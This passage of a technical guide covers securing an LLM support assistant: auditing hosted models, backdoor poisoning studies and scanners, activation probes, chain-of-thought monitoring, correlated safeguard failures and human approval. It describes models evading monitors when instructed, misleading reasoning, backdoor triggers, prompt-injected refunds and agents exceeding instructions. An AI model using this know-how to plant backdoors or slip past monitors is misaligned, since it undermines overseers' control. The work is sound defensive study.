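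A verifier doesn't have to check everything. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a training project that used computers run by strangers and checked their work with TOPLOC, up to 100 times faster than the strangers produced it. The project could check random batches and penalise invalid ones, so cheating didn't pay. *IMMACULATE* (2026) makes the same economic argument for commercial providers, who would prove a small random share of requests and keep their weights confidential. If a provider cheats on a share *p* of requests and the customer checks *n* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

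1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 5%, 100 checks have a 99.4% chance of including at least one affected request. But an attacker who wants one false refund doesn't need to cheat on 5% of requests. If only one in 10,000 is affected, 100 checks have about a 1% chance of including one, and the company would need about 30,000 checks for a 95% chance. The company would do better to check every request that leads to a refund, using a method that works on a single short output.

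### Auditing a provider that keeps its weights secret

Re-execution requires a copy of the weights, so it suits open models and providers checking their own servers, but customers of a closed model can't use it. They can ask the provider for proofs or attestation, or test the service from outside.

An outside test compares the service's answers with those of a reference that the customer trusts, such as the developer's own service. The method in *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses the distribution of one-token answers to everyday questions and needs at most a few hundred output tokens per audit. It can catch a provider that silently substitutes another model, and its varied questions make the test hard to recognise, but it isn't designed to catch one that imitates the claimed model's answers. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) cites earlier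 evidence that audits based only on output or style are often not robust against realistic substitution.

Sensitivity also varies with the model. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, a simple text classifier in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) scored 1.00 at detecting 4-bit compression of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, but only 0.53 for the version with 8 billion. Outside tests can also produce false alarms about an honest provider. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that instructions added by the provider can change the text so much that a test identifies the right model as a different one. They instead look at which tools the model calls, which the added instructions affect much less. With only three tools, though, the support company might find that several models make nearly the same choices.

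The company also has no outside reference, because nobody else runs its fine-tuned model. It can make its own by saving the assistant's answers to a few hundred test requests on the day of approval and repeating the requests every week. A clear shift in the answers would mean that something has changed since approval. By Camargo's result, the shift wouldn't reveal what changed. The comparison also wouldn't detect a fault that was already there on the day of approval.

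### A poisoned model with a valid signature

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase. If the model had a backdoor before the company signed it, all four controls work correctly but fail to detect it. The hashes match, the provenance record lists the right supplier, and the attestation report lists the approved files. Re-execution also finds nothing wrong, because the verifier's copy has the same backdoor.

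In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere tested how much poisoned data it takes to plant a backdoor in a model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but not with 100. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would make poisoning less practical as datasets grow.

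The study doesn't show that 250 documents can compromise a finished commercial assistant. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. They planted only simple behaviours. A complicated one, such as misstating certain refunds, might need more examples. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

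Backdoors from this early stage of training also exist in somewhat larger models. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied models with up to 24 billion parameters in which a trigger switches the output language. In each model, they identified the ten components that respond most to the trigger and the ten that do most to set the output language in normal use. Three to six components were on both lists, according to their overlap figures. They hope this overlap will help detect backdoors, but it probably also makes them harder to remove without damaging normal behaviour.

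The company has more control over its own fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues again found there that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The poisoned examples in the study contained both a request and the unwanted answer. Customers write only the requests in the tickets the assistant learned from, but a contractor who prepares the dataset could write both. The company can reduce this risk by accepting only replies it can trace to an employee's account and by limiting how many examples come from any one person.

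OWASP also suggests dividing the training data at random among several models and ignoring any model whose answer differs from the others. If 250 poisoned examples are split among five models, each learns from only about 50. That may be too few for the attack to work, but the attack that failed with 100 documents involved a different kind of training, so it doesn't establish a safe number for tickets. The company would pay for five models, each trained on a fifth of the data, and OWASP notes that the method becomes less effective as the number of poisoned examples grows.

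### Backdoor scanners and behavioural tests

A scanner can look for a backdoor when the trigger and its effect are unknown. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner for open-weight models that searches for poisoned examples the model has memorised and works out likely triggers from them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner flagged 36 of 41 poisoned models and none of 13 clean ones when the backdoor always produced the same output. On a task with more varied outputs, it found a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models.

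If those rates applied to the support company's model, a clean scan would be useful evidence. If the company had put the chance of a backdoor at 1%, a clean result from a scanner that misses 5 of 41 would lower it to about 0.12%. However, the tested models had at most 14 billion parameters, and the scanner mainly looks for fixed triggers. *ToxScreen* (2026), a set of paired clean and poisoned models for testing defences, includes triggers that are a style of writing or a group of related names. The scanner also depends on the model repeating what it memorised, which can be rare. When *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this assumption on another backdoored model, only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor.

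Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searches a model's weights for backdoor triggers without running the model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the search ranked part of the trigger above every other token in the vocabulary. Both models tested had fewer than half a billion parameters. When Khilar trained eight models to evade the search, the trigger no longer ranked first overall, but it still ranked first in at least one of the places the search examined. An attacker who knows how a scanner works can therefore lower its detection rate well below the published figure. Detectors that monitor activations while the model runs are another option.

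Behavioural tests are better at finding faults that affect ordinary requests than at finding hidden triggers. A few hundred test tickets would probably expose a badly compressed model or a broken template, but they are unlikely to contain a trigger that an attacker chose because it is rare. If the trigger appears in one ordinary ticket in a million, 10,000 test tickets have about a 1% chance of including it. Tests are still worth repeating after every change of model, template or settings, because accidental faults are common and the tests take little effort.

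The refund tool's lookup in the payment database also helps, because it works the same way whether a wrong amount came from a ticket, a faulty setting or a backdoor. The company should keep the last approved weights, template and settings so that staff can restore them while they look for the cause. If a backdoor was there before approval, the old version has it too, and the company will need a different base model or new training data.

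## Reading the model's internal signals

An assistant that checked the payment record and one that followed a note hidden in the ticket can propose the same refund. A check on outputs cannot tell the two proposals apart, but a safeguard that reads the computation behind them might, because that computation differs. The safeguard can read the model's activations or, less directly, the reasoning that many models write before they answer.

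As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long. This list is the activation vector for that token and layer. It reflects much of what the model has worked out about the text so far, but its numbers come without labels. A probe is a small classifier that learns to interpret them. Developers run the model on examples already marked as harmful or harmless, record the vectors, and fit a set of weights that tells the two groups apart. A linear probe, the simplest kind, turns an activation vector *x* with *d* numbers into a score:

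*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*_d*x*_d + *b*

It converts the score to a value between 0 and 1 and raises an alarm if that value exceeds a threshold τ:

1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)) > τ

An invented example uses a vector of only three numbers, *x* = (0.5, −1.0, 2.0), with *w* = (1.2, 0.4, 0.9) and *b* = −1.5. The score is 0.6 − 0.4 + 1.8 − 1.5 = 0.5, which converts to about 0.62. The probe raises an alarm if τ is 0.6 but not if it is 0.8. The model computes its activations anyway, so the only extra work is this short sum.

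### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Google used the findings when it added probes to public versions of Gemini. The training data contained only short prompts or conversations, including ordinary requests, attack requests, and legitimate security questions that resemble attacks. The tests deliberately used different material, including prompts of around 900,000 tokens.

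Attacks are rare in real traffic, so the researchers chose thresholds that counted a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a miss. They compared the probes with separate language models that read the same prompts:

| Test | Simple linear probe | Google's selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as a separate classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| False blocks, ordinary short requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
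| False blocks, legitimate security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False blocks, ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Misses, short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses, attacks inside long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Misses, attacks spread over a conversation | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Misses, known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Misses, attacks that another model disguised | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

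The simple probe missed nearly every attack inside a long prompt because it averages the scores of all tokens. Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens that score 5 each and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens the average is 0.2, but in one of 900,000 it is almost exactly −1, so the probe misses the request. Using the highest token score instead causes false alarms, because a long harmless prompt has 900,000 chances to produce one high score. One such probe raised false alarms on 82% of ordinary long prompts. As a compromise, the selected probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

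The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the separate classifier. Kramár and colleagues also tried a cascade, in which the probe decides the clear cases and a language model reads the uncertain ones. One cascade made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty ranges mostly overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. None of these methods solved the problem of attackers adapting to the defence.

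### Anthropic's combined system

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) combine a probe with a separate classifier to protect Claude against jailbreaks meant to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They trained both on synthetic conversations written to match a list of permitted and forbidden content that Anthropic calls a constitution. The linear probe reads every layer of Claude and updates its score as Claude writes. When the score passes a threshold, a classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

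| Safeguard | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

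The approach in the last row saves a lot of computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for even a small separate model.

There is weaker evidence that the last system is also the hardest to break. Testers found one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts, so the true rate could be as high as 0.028 per 1,000, which is higher than any jailbreak rate in the table. The systems also guarded different Claude models. The table's comparison of refusal rates, 0.073% against 0.050%, is fairer than the one Cunningham and colleagues make between 0.05% and the 0.38% that *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gave for the original system. The two-stage system without a probe refused slightly less often.

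At its chosen threshold, the probe flagged about 5.5% of real traffic, far too much for it to be used alone. Of the 55,000 requests it flagged in every million, the full system refused 500. The probe is useful partly because its mistakes differ from those of a text classifier. A second email filter of the same kind would lack this advantage. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less with those of a separate classifier than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and that combining different kinds of detectors stopped more recorded attacks.

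### Alarms on new data

Researchers often rate a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. A high AUROC does not guarantee a usable alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested monitors that combined activations with observable behaviour and had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935 on two benchmarks. At thresholds set for 5% false alarms, they detected only 64% and 72% of the harmful cases. On AgentDojo, an activation monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 detected none of 38 cases at the 5% setting. That sample was slightly smaller than the 40 cases required in advance, but the result is still bad. A threshold meant to give 10% false alarms gave about 19–20% on the test data.

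A probe also has many chances to raise a false alarm during a single agent task. If each of 20 steps has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of harmless tasks will set off at least one. A company therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate per task, using enough harmless tasks to estimate it. On another benchmark, the researchers had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting the threshold. They declined to set one because, even with no alarms in those 23 cases, the true false-alarm rate could still be 12%.

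A model update also creates a problem, because the probe's weights and threshold were fitted to the old model's activations. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) notes that most earlier studies tested probes only on the models they were built for. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) later found that an update can leave a probe's ranking of cases largely intact but make its old threshold wrong. Rechecking the ranking missed most of the damaging updates. Estimating the false-alarm rate on a trusted set of harmless prompts caught most of them, and the support company could repeat that test after every round of fine-tuning.

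### Written reasoning

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes before its answer. A monitor, usually another language model, can read it for signs of trouble. If the support assistant writes "the supervisor's note approves £140", an employee can see that the amount came from the ticket. Reading the chain of thought requires no access to activations and no labelled training set. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring it alongside other safeguards, but warns that this misses some misbehaviour and may become less useful as models change.

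Some evidence suggests that monitoring a model's reasoning works in practice. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), OpenAI believes its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face if it had been running, though this is the company's own judgement after the event.

The chain of thought is not a log of the computation. The model produces it token by token, just as it produces an answer, and training that rewards correct answers doesn't force the text to describe how the model reached them. Davies and Bearman distinguish three ways in which it can mislead a monitor:

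- The model has already settled on an answer and then writes a plausible justification. For example, the assistant could cite the payment record when the note in the ticket had decided the matter.
- The model needs the extra computing steps that come with writing the text, but the words don't describe what those steps do.
- The wording carries a meaning that an ordinary reader would not notice.

Each of the three needs a different test. For example, a tester can change a hint and check whether the reasoning mentions it, or can remove part of the reasoning or reword it and check whether the answer changes.

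Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment that tested whether models mention the hints that change their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava object that a hint can shape the written steps without being named. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful according to other measures. The original figures may therefore overstate how often the reasoning is false, but a monitor that looks for a mention of the hint would still miss most cases.

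### Monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

Monitorability is how well a monitor can recognise particular features of a model's behaviour, such as an intention to cause harm. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, reported that monitorability had decreased compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. As recently as March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had presented models' poor control over their reasoning as reassuring.

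OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decline in ordinary tests to shorter, less informative reasoning. Most of the difference disappeared when Astra wrote more, though in some tests the text remained less faithful or harder to read. Monitors given only the model's actions did better on Astra than on Sol, while monitors given everything generally did worse.

When testers instructed Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stresses that its evidence comes largely from such instructed tests, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. Both points are relevant to the chance of harm, but neither restores the monitor's ability to detect it.

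The UK AI Security Institute measured two abilities behind the concern. Without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve competition mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, while Sol could solve ones that take people 3.6 minutes. Astra followed instructions about the form of its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. The institute did not test whether Astra evades monitors, and it cautions that the mathematics figure may be too high if similar problems were in the training data.

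The decline may continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) links better base models and some architectural changes to stronger reasoning without written steps, and concludes that monitoring will become harder as models grow more capable. The study relies on indirect measures, which it describes as imperfect. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts were concerned that Astra uses a looped architecture, which repeats parts of the computation internally, and that competitors would take the idea further. OpenAI has not fully confirmed the design.

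Developers may be able to reverse part of the loss. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) summarises experiments in which researchers rewarded models for reasoning that reveals more about their answers. Monitorability improved in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less useful. Training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide misbehaviour instead of stopping, but this method doesn't involve such training. It has not yet been tested on a model like Astra.

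Seeing a model's reasoning, even in full, can make a monitor worse at catching violations. Exame reports a simulated security exercise in which the UK institute had GPT-6.2 Astra review GPT-6 Astra's violations. The reviewer missed 19% of them when it had only the record of actions and 51% when it also had the full reasoning. An ideal monitor could have ignored the reasoning, so the problem was how this one used it. It may have accepted plausible excuses, but OpenAI doesn't explain the result or give the number of records. Other studies found that the reasoning helped. A company should therefore test a monitor with and without the reasoning before it pays for access.

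### Whether internal access is necessary

The theorems on filters described earlier do not settle whether a check with access to the model's weights would do better. The strongest practical argument for internal access is that activations can contain information missing from the text. This extra information could lower the error frontier, the best trade-off between misses and false blocks that a check can achieve. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and text classifiers make different mistakes, which supports this argument.

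Kramár and colleagues' results suggest that access to a model's internal signals isn't necessary, at least for detecting harmful requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given only the text, had a lower weighted error than any probe in their comparison. Internal access mainly reduced the compute needed for detection enough to run it on every request, but the probes still missed some harmful requests.

Both teams also trained their probes to recognise requests for dangerous help. Neither tested whether a probe can detect that a refund amount came from a customer's note, or that a sentence came from an old ticket in the training data. The AgentDojo result suggests that agent tasks may be harder. For the refund, a lookup in the payment database gives an exact answer without a probe. An internal signal would be more valuable when no such record exists, such as when someone has added a backdoor to the model.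 But changing the model's weights also changes its activations, so a probe built for the approved model may become unreliable on the altered one.

### Who can read the signals

The party that runs the model can record its activations. A deployer that uses the model through an interface usually can't, and how much of the reasoning it can see varies. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a September survey, Anthropic offered a setting that returns the full reasoning, while OpenAI returned only summaries. Providers have a reason to restrict the full reasoning because it is useful for distillation. In the UK institute's tests of Astra, up to 80% of summaries were also missing from long simulated cyber tasks.

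*Self-hosting* gives the company the most access. If the support company ran an open model on its own machines, it could read the activations and the full reasoning, and decide when the model changes. It would need suitable chips and staff to run them, and might have to accept a less capable model. The probe would add almost nothing to the computing bill, but someone would have to collect labelled examples, such as refunds prompted by planted notes and others prompted by the payment record, and recheck the threshold after each update.

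With *provider-supplied risk signals*, the provider runs the probe and returns a warning with the answer, and the enforcement layer could then hold a flagged email for review. This is much cheaper for the deployer. The provider already has the activations, and OpenAI says it monitors all tool-using work in Astra's external deployment for misaligned behaviour. But a provider's probe for cyberattacks would not help the support company detect a false refund. The company also can't check the score, so it would need the provider to publish miss and false-block rates for relevant tasks and to announce updates. Returning only "hold for review" is safer than returning a detailed score, because an attacker with access to the assistant could use the score to refine an attack.

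*Outside audits* let someone other than the provider examine what deployers cannot. Some developers have shared their models' raw reasoning with METR, a non-profit evaluator, under agreed terms. Davies and Bearman want developers to report five things: outside access to the reasoning and relevant details of the architecture, the reasoning's readability, its faithfulness, the share of harmful behaviour that monitors miss, and how much the reasoning improves detection. They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published some of these measures but not all. The companies also used different methods, which makes their results hard to compare.

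Auditors depend on the provider for time and access. The UK institute did not complete its tests of Astra's monitorability in agent tasks. In the later exercise, OpenAI temporarily asked the institute to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. The institute said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. The restriction also raises the risk that the monitor shares the monitored model's blind spots, because both come from the same family. Even a thorough audit of the provider's general model would not cover the support company's fine-tuned version, and it could not stop a false refund when the assistant proposes it.

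## Whether a control compensates for a gap

The support company now has a long list of possible controls, and the evidence for them comes from very different tests. Before it relies on one, it has to decide whether that control makes up for a particular event the enforcement layer misses. Six questions help with this:

1. What is the unseen event? "A data leak" is too vague to test. "An email to one customer mentions another customer's dispute" is specific enough.
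2. What information does the control add? A check that reads the same evidence as the existing one will often miss the same cases.
3. When does it act? A review of the final reply can't recall an email that a tool has already sent.
4. What is the evidence that it works? This could be a proof, a measurement on the company's own system, or somebody else's test of something similar.
5. What does it cost, including the legitimate work it stops?
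6. What risk remains, and who in the company has accepted it?

Suppose someone proposes having a second language model read every outgoing email. If that model gets only the email, it fails on the second question, because the existing filter already has the same text. If it also gets Ms Okafor's record, which the filter lacks, it can flag any personal detail that isn't in her record.

The table applies the questions to five events from the running example.

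| Unseen event | Control | Information added, and when it acts | Evidence | Cost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A background program uploads customer data | Default-deny network egress | The destination, before the connection opens | It stopped both direct connections in the guardscope runs | Someone has to maintain the list | Data sent to approved services |
| An email to Ms Okafor mentions Mr Lind's dispute | Access to the open case only | Whose case is open, before the model reads anything | A broader filter cut failures from 57.6% to 0.2% in a synthetic test | The assistant can't compare cases | Details about other people in her own record |
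| A reply repeats an old ticket | Retrieval instead of training on tickets | The employee's permissions, before the model reads the ticket | Follows from the design | Longer contexts and a weaker house style | Leaks from the context, and the provider's own training data |
| A ticket causes a refund the company doesn't owe | Lookup in the payment database | Amounts paid and returned, before the payment | A similar fixed rule protected one field in industrial tests | Some development work | False claims about the product |
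| The provider runs an altered model | Attestation | Hashes of the running software, before the company sends data | Good against network intruders, weak against people with physical access | Slightly slower answers, and the provider has to support it | Backdoors that were there at approval |

All five controls act before the model reads the data or before the harmful action takes effect, and none depends on recognising a bad email from its wording. The control in the third row hasn't been measured, but it needs measurement least, because a model can't have memorised a ticket that was never in its training data. If the company had to train on the tickets, differential privacy could replace retrieval in that row, though the model would be somewhat less capable.

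### How often two controls miss together

Suppose one control misses 10% of violations, another misses 5%, and either can block an action. If their failures are independent, together they miss 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of violations, or 50 out of 10,000. If the first control misses everything the second misses, together they miss 5%, or 500 out of 10,000, and the first control adds nothing.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for the cases in between:

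joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. With rates of 10% and 5%, a correlation of 0.2 gives a joint miss rate of about 1.8%. The highest possible correlation for this pair is about 0.69, which gives a joint miss rate of 5%, the same as the better control alone.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured these correlations on 560 agent actions that the checks should have blocked. The checks included a layer of 174 fixed text patterns and four language models acting as judges. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time. The fixed patterns missed 13.4% of the actions, but only 1.3% got past both the patterns and one of those judges,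 about what independent errors would produce.

The median correlation between two judges was 0.34 or 0.43, depending on whether a referral to a human counted as a catch. With those correlations, the controls in the example above would together miss about 3%, roughly midway between the best and worst cases.

Yang's result supports pairing a model with a fixed rule, but nobody in the tests was trying to evade the checks. Yang found no correlation between the rules' failures and the judges' failures, but had too little data to establish that they fail independently. On a test set from another team, which was hard for every layer, the rules and the judges shared many more of their misses. Even a control that fails independently of the others can fail too often to be much use. The rules missed 52.9% of the violations in a set about cloud services, which they weren't written for.

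A control's miss rate is also a poor guide to what it adds. When Yang gave the pattern layer extra rules for cloud services, its miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%. But every combination of three judges already caught every case the new rules added, so the combined system caught nothing new. The company should therefore check which violations a new control catches that all the existing ones miss.

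A second judge from a different developer may still make many of the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, which is some reason to switch, but it also found that accurate models share more errors. Later results suggest that the second effect matters more. Yang got no clear benefit from a judge made by another developer. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested leading models from three providers that were each right 91–93% of the time. The models made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

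Hossain, Yousefi and Lim also express the problem as an equivalent number of independent judges. For *n* judges with an average error correlation of ρ, it is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Their main group of ten judges had a correlation of 0.206, so it provided about as much statistical evidence as 3.5 independent judges. That doesn't mean three or four judges would vote as accurately as ten. The judges were also choosing the better of two answers, not checking an agent's actions. Even so, the result agrees with Yang's finding, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge.

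False blocks accumulate too. If either of two controls can block an action, and their false-block rates are 2% and 3%, together they wrongly block between 3% and 5% of permitted actions. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a system of seven safeguards against jailbreaks. It refused 83% of harmless test requests, compared with the 60% predicted from measuring each safeguard separately.

The company could require both controls to agree before an action is blocked. This reduces false blocks, but the pair misses whatever either control misses, so miss rates of 10% and 5% give a joint rate of 10% to 15%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that works this way. A fast first stage flags suspicious calls, and a slower second stage can clear them. Adding the second stage cut false blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls, but raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%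 on 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate with both stages could be from about 9% to 30%.

### Credentials and limits

Some controls reduce the damage without detecting its cause. They are useful when the company can't tell whether a ticket, a backdoor or an ordinary bug made the assistant misbehave.

If the assistant holds a database password that opens every record, only the enforcement layer keeps it from Mr Lind's record, and any program that gets around the layer can use the same password. The company can instead issue a separate access token for each task. The token for Ms Okafor's case would open only her record and expire after ten minutes. Because the database itself checks the token, these limits also apply to a program that never passes through the layer.

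Microsoft says its toolkit doesn't track which credentials an agent holds or revoke them when a task ends. In its example, an agent receives an email token for one task and keeps it during the next, which doesn't involve email. Anyone who takes over the agent during the second task can send email. Microsoft recommends short-lived credentials from a separate secret manager and a narrower set of tools for each task.

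Task tokens have moderate drawbacks. The service that issues them becomes part of the trusted base, since a mistake there could open every record, and a long task may fail halfway when its token expires. They also don't protect the one record the assistant is allowed to open. But if the company has 50,000 customers, a token for one case exposes one customer's record instead of all 50,000.

Spending limits cap losses from any cause. Suppose the company limits total refunds to £2,000 a day and compares its payments with its orders every third day. A faulty assistant can then lose at most £6,000 before someone could notice. Daily comparisons would reduce this to £2,000 without changing the limit. On a busy day, the limit will delay some refunds that customers are owed.

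Rate limits work less well for disclosure. A cap of 200 emails a day limits how many customers can receive someone else's details, but a single email may do all the harm.

### Human approval

Human approval performed poorly in the largest test of it, though many companies treat it as the last and best safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who used the coding agent in a test environment. Once per session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

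Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers would have added little to it. Of the 1,053 commands, the classifier missed 116, and the testers refused only six of those. Both therefore missed 110, or 10.4%, compared with 11.0% for the classifier alone. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed 9.5%.

Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify a new default setting. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, so an engineer responsible for a live system might be more careful. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. But refusals fell during a session, as one would expect from approval fatigue, where people stop reading prompts because nearly all of them are harmless.

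In real use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure is weaker evidence than the experiment, since most of the commands probably deserve approval. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, perhaps because they read plans more carefully or because plans need changes more often.

Reports of actual damage suggest that user review fails for two separate reasons. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt gave too little information, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. A few reports involved both.

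Better prompts can help with the second cause. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 960 proposed actions. In one example, a user lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file that contains raw invoice rows. The recipient is right and the file name looks harmless, so the reviewer needs to know how the agent made the file.

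| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The call, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

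Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, since each group had only 20 people. Half of the proposed actions were unsafe, so the volunteers had far more reason to be suspicious than an employee who rarely sees a bad email. Even so, people with the best prompt approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions. A monitor that traces where the data came from also has to supply the statement of the effect. In a separate test, the researchers' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations.

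The approval also has to apply to the exact action the system carries out. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) found in simulations that an approval not tied to a specific action could always be reused for a different one. So if an employee approves an email to Ms Okafor, the layer should store the approved text and address, and send exactly that text to that address.

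Automated checks often refer doubtful cases to a person, so their results depend on how well that person reviews them. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 violations for review. It missed 1.4% of the violations if every referral counts as a catch, and 9.8% if none does. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of the referred violations, the same rate as Anthropic's testers, the miss rate would be about 8.7%. The company can't use the 1.4% figure until it has measured how many referred violations its own reviewers catch.

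Reviewers' time is also limited. If the assistant writes 400 emails a day and each takes 33 seconds to review, reviewing them all takes about 3.7 hours. If an exact rule selects the 20 emails that contain something not in the customer's own record, review takes 11 minutes, and the reviewer has a reason to look closely at each one.

### Reversible and irreversible harm

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a way to choose which actions need approval. Fixed rules sort actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. The rules block dangerous actions and allow low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that permission prompts should tell the user whether the action is recoverable.

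For the support company, a wrong entry in a customer's record is usually reversible, because staff can restore the old value. A wrong refund is partly reversible, because some customers will return the money. An email that tells Ms Okafor about Mr Lind's dispute is irreversible, because nobody can make her forget it. The company should therefore spend most of its reviewers' time on emails, even though refunds look more dangerous because they involve money. It should also limit the total number of small reversible errors, because a thousand wrong entries could take weeks to correct.

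A delay can make an irreversible action reversible for a while. If the mail server holds each email for ten minutes, staff can stop the whole batch when they notice the first bad one. The delay does nothing if nobody checks during those ten minutes, and a similar delay in a live chat would annoy a customer waiting for a reply.

### Logs, shutdown and recovery

After something goes wrong, the company has to find out which customers it affected. An intruder or a misbehaving agent might alter the log to hide this. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable by including the previous entry's hash in each new one:

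*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

If someone changes Monday's entry, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. The company also has to send the latest hash to a separate system regularly, perhaps every hour, because otherwise an intruder could rewrite the whole chain. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published a design of this kind in 1998.

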